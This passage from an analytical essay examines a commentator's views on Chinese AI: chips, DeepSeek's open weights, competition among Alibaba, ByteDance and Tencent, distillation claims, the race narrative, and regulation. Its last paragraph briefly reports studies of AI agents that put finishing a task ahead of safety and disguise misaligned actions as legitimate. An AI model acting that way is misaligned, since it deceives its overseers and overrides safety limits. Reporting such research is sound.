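The advantages she described were real. In *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, an excerpt from their book, Ngai and Leung (2026) also describe cheaper electricity and discounted land for Chinese data centres, though they add that the centres are straining regional grids. Shao was right to make her forecast depend on chips, which remained China's weak point. China's best processors still lagged behind imported ones, and according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the United States owned far more AI chips than China, and more advanced ones.

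Fortune's article was mostly about building data centres, though its headline was about an advantage in adopting AI. Shao argued the point about adoption more directly in her March 2025 lecture at Tsinghua. Guery reported her view that American firms were concentrating on chatbots while Chinese firms put AI into factories, hospitals and supply chains.

China may well lead in particular uses of AI, but a general lead in adoption is unproven. Experts quoted in Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (2026) agreed with Shao about consumer apps. But *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict one another. Ngai and Leung wrote that large Chinese corporations, especially state-owned ones, prize headcount and resist automation.

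President Trump's tariffs prompted the third commentary. In *U.S. tariffs will hasten, not slow, China’s drive for tech self-sufficiency*, Shao (2025) argued that China had been preparing for a second trade war since 2018 by building chip plants, cloud computing and renewable power. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek had relied on the H20, until then the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could legally sell in China. She argued that a full ban would push them towards Huawei, and that the next such ban "may mean very little" to Chinese AI.

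She was less sure about the tariffs themselves. By her account, they could slow Chinese AI as well as speed it up, because Chinese AI start-ups sell to other technology companies, which delay their plans when trade is uncertain. She also wrote that Beijing was concentrating on robots and electric cars rather than trying to out-compete the United States in AI infrastructure. Six months earlier, she had suggested that infrastructure could decide the winner.

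By 2026 China had adapted but was far from independent. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin called the shortage of computing power "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but added that Chinese labs still wanted more high-end chips. Export controls can encourage Huawei and still leave Chinese labs short of computing power for years, and Shao's commentary deals mainly with the first effect.

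### The DeepSeek moment and open weights

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. It seemed to match American competitors for much less money. DeepSeek's parent company claimed that training cost only $6 million, though critics suspected hidden costs. Investors and journalists came to see Chinese AI differently, a change many people now call the "DeepSeek moment".

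Shao's account of R1 on Analyse Asia is largely about reputation. Before R1, start-ups had trouble raising money because Chinese investors wanted proof that an idea worked, and only the big internet companies had both the cash and the technical understanding to back them. After R1, those companies could talk about their own research, having kept quiet for years. Alibaba, for example, could point out that it had been developing its Qwen models all along. Senior executives told Shao they were relieved that foreign newspapers were writing about them as businesses again and not just as a "weather vane" for Chinese politics. Shao knew the subject well from working in corporate communications during the quiet years.

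Investors did return to China's technology shares, and an April article in Fortune (2026) credited DeepSeek with reviving their interest. Two AI start-ups, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas (better known as Zhipu or Z.ai), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by April their shares had risen 370 and 700 percent. But by October, CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026) was reporting a downturn and worries about profits.

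DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download, run and change the model. Shao told Leong that "open weight" is a more accurate term for such models than the common "open source", because developers usually keep some other parts, such as the training data, private.

She gave Leong several reasons why Chinese labs do this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes in sharing technology and thinks open work attracts and keeps the best researchers. He also wants his models to be widely used and Chinese engineers to lead the field. Many founders were born in the 1980s and 1990s and have "a chip on their shoulder" because the world called the previous generation copycats. Publishing a model lets others check that it is new. Labs also have a commercial reason to publish if models are becoming a commodity, because the money will be in products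 built on top of them, and a free model spreads through other companies' customers.

Shao had already wondered whether the commercial part would work. In AI Proem's *Has China Gone All In on Open-Source, Open-Weight, and Why?*, from about May 2025, she cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which 83 percent of enterprises preferred open models and only 21 percent would pay extra for closed ones. She had expected consumers to want free software but had not expected companies to want it too. If companies adapted free models themselves, the start-ups she had praised for building specialised tools might have little to sell.

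She offered an answer a year later in AI Proem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab*, pointing out that a free model still costs money to run. Most customers don't want to buy and maintain the hardware, so they pay the developer to run the model for them. She wrote that open source "disciplines" profits, because the developer can't charge very much when customers could leave and run the model themselves.

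This explains how a lab can have revenue but not necessarily a good business. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can run the same model and undercut the lab that paid to develop it. Shao considers customers who run a model themselves, but not these rival hosts. Ngai and Leung also quote a Chinese founder, Chloe Fang, who said that companies use open models to win users abroad and then release better closed ones, so openness may be temporary for some labs.

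Shao argues more broadly in the V4 post that open weights let Chinese labs share research. The labs don't have enough chips, money or people to solve the same problem separately. DeepSeek works on the basic design and efficiency of models, Z.ai on coding, Moonshot on long tasks and MiniMax on voice and video. Each can study what the others publish. In that sense they resemble departments of one large lab, though she stresses that they still compete for customers and staff.

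She also heard from people in the industry that DeepSeek had delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run properly on Huawei's chips. If so, she wrote, DeepSeek "took one for the team", because other labs could now learn from its work. She called the company a national strategic asset "in function", even if the state doesn't own it.

Nathan Lambert, the American researcher, had visited most of the leading Chinese labs shortly before Shao put this theory to him on her podcast. He agreed that the labs were specialising, but considered that normal for businesses and was sceptical that DeepSeek served as their common base. Some of the labs had told him that V4 seemed more complicated than necessary. American labs can also download V4, so Chinese labs aren't the only ones that can learn from its design.

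V4 was a limited success. Its developers put it three to six months behind the best models, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger and that the model had probably still relied on Nvidia chips. Three to six months is much less than the two-year gap Shao had accepted in 2024. The result also fits her more modest claim that sharing helps China get more from each scarce chip, since she concedes in the same post that the United States has better chips and more computing power.

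### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

When Shao compared the three big internet companies for Leong in July 2025, she started from what each one already sold. She likened Alibaba to Microsoft because its main AI business was cloud computing for other companies, and said it wasn't putting many resources into consumer products. ByteDance had huge amounts of video to train on and was strongest in image and video models. It also had Doubao, a popular chatbot, which Shao thought had an awkward relationship with the company's main app.

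Shao calls the problem a lack of "functional adjacency". People swipe through Douyin passively and don't type questions into it. They already type messages in WeChat, and as she explained in AI Proem's *Why Tencent's Integration of DeepSeek Into its AI App*, they also use its search bar to find news and tutorials. A chatbot in WeChat is just another chat window, and it can draw on articles that outside search engines can't easily find.

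Tencent had its own model, Hunyuan, but early in 2025 it added DeepSeek to WeChat and to its chatbot app, Yuanbao. (Shao mistakenly told Leong that Yuanbao was the model.) She thought it was "game over on the consumer end" once Tencent had combined a leading model with 1.2 billion users.

By the end of 2025, Doubao had 155 million weekly users, DeepSeek's own app about 82 million and Yuanbao 21 million, according to figures from the data company QuestMobile cited by Sun (2026). In 2026 a Tencent executive acknowledged that Yuanbao was behind both Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, as Global Neighbours' *Tencent Cloud expands AI agent push as Yuanbao races to catch rivals* reported. Shao's figure for Doubao, over 400 million monthly users, looks too high, because CIW's *Tencent’s AI gamble runs through WeChat* later put the number at just over 340 million.

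Her description of Alibaba was accurate at the time. Caixin Global (2025) drew the same contrast between Alibaba's cloud and Tencent's consumer apps in June 2025. But Alibaba has since tied Qwen to its shopping and payment apps, and Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, called that effort "commendable", according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration*.

Functional adjacency may still be a useful idea. Yuanbao is a separate app, so its numbers don't show how well a chatbot does inside WeChat, and Tencent was still testing a WeChat agent privately in June 2026. Tencent's market value rose by about $51 billion in a day after reports of the test came out, so investors evidently expect the fit to matter. But Doubao shows that a chatbot can become very popular without that fit. Shao became more guarded soon after talking to Leong. In AI Proem's *Tencent’s AI Strategy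 and WAIC Product Launches*, written after she attended a private event at Tencent's Hong Kong office, she noted continuing internal competition and said high-level strategy was lagging.

### Copying and the race narrative

Shao thinks Chinese companies no longer merely copy. She told TIME, as quoted on *In the News*, that Chinese people used to be happy to copy "just so they wouldn't go hungry", but now "seek a sense of mission". Her best evidence is DeepSeek's engineering, which got good results from limited hardware and which other labs can inspect.

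The most serious accusation since then has been about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that month that critics responded by pointing to disputes over Anthropic's own data collection. Anthropic may be hypocritical, but that doesn't address whether the three companies did what it alleged.

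A lab can invent an efficient design and also take a shortcut by training on a rival model's answers, but Shao's argument addresses only the design. When Leong remarked that DeepSeek had distilled heavily from American models and from Qwen, Shao went on to talk about ByteDance.

Lambert offered her a more moderate criticism. He described the Chinese labs as "fast-following", meaning that they see what a leading American model can do and then try to do it well and cheaply. He expected them to invent new kinds of models less often than OpenAI. Shao partly agreed, but thought this might change with younger founders, who seemed to her more confident and individualistic. She mentioned the "outrageous outfits" on the streets of Shanghai, though these are weak evidence about research.

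She objects more strongly to the race narrative, the idea that either the United States or China will win at AI. She told Leong that knowledge and talent cross borders too easily for AI to be such a contest, and that companies mostly want to build profitable products. She also said that American labs care much more than Chinese ones about reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. She wants people to treat China as "a normal market". She didn't mention that her own October 2024 commentary opened by asking who would win the "AI arms race".

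Others have since reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) calls the race framework an oversimplification, and Ngai and Leung describe two parallel races with different costs and customers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the narrative in Washington to officials who thought that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

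If those officials were right, though, it wouldn't matter much that Chinese founders only want to sell software, because a government could still use their models for military or intelligence work. Supporters of the race narrative are worried about what states could do, and Shao's argument about what companies want doesn't address that worry. She grants that AI matters for national security, and in April 2025 she called for "clear guardrails" to protect it, but she hasn't said what they should be.

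The Chinese state's role is also a problem for her idea of a normal market. The same Brookings discussion describes Chinese AI as driven by state planning. China's president, Xi Jinping, gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, and Scientific American quoted him calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Shao has cited the state's role herself. She credited China's "command economy" with building data centres quickly, and later suggested that DeepSeek might be sharing its work because of "some pressure from up top". Chinese AI companies can compete hard while the government steers them, and that steering is part of what investors, who are many of her readers, need to understand.

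### Risk and regulation

Shao writes much less about the dangers of AI than about the business. Her fullest comments on the dangers are in the AI6P interview, where she said companies should explain how they collect training data and how it could bias a model's answers. She was relaxed about consent, saying people accept the use of their data when they join online platforms. She worried more about young people who grow up with AI and may not be able to tell its writing from a person's. Asked how to teach them, she said she was "still struggling with it".

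In her 2025 lecture to student journalists, Shao recommended fact-checking and human judgment to counter disinformation and bias, He Yiran (2025) reported for Global Business Journalism. The advice is sensible for that audience, though it leaves most of the checking and judging to the reader.

In her May 2025 post on open weights, she also noted that AI tasks can use up to 33 times as much energy as software built for one purpose. She was cautious about China's aim of running its data centres entirely on renewable power by the early 2030s: "This, let's see".

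She was more definite about companion chatbots, the "fake boyfriends, fake girlfriends" popular in Asia. She told Leong that they "borderline need regulatory control, especially with kids". Chinese regulators issued rules on such services in April 2026, with stronger protection for children, and the rules took effect in July, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). She and Jasmine Sun also discussed regulation and "AI psychosis", the delusions some people develop while using chatbots, in the first episode of Shao's podcast.

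Shao has said little about advanced AI. She told Leong that the technology was "potentially very dangerous" for humanity and that countries should work together on regulating it, even if that slowed development somewhat. Her April 2025 commentary lists AI safety among the fields where the United States and China could cooperate. She doesn't say what they might agree on or how either could check that the other was complying.

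Her guests have gone further. Lambert told her that open models guard against a few companies gaining too much power, and she said Tiezhen Wang had made a similar point about monopolies. She was sympathetic to both. Anthropic takes the opposite view in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, warning that copied models can lack the original's safeguards and that releasing them openly spreads the danger beyond any government's control. Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it sells closed models and supports export controls, but its point about control is sound, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Shao's two long posts on open weights cover price, research and profit, but don't discuss misuse.

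In these posts, commentaries and interviews, Shao also does not develop a position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Chinese researchers are working on it, and the newsletter AI Safety in China describes a series of their studies on AI agents, including cases where agents put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguised misaligned actions as legitimate ones.
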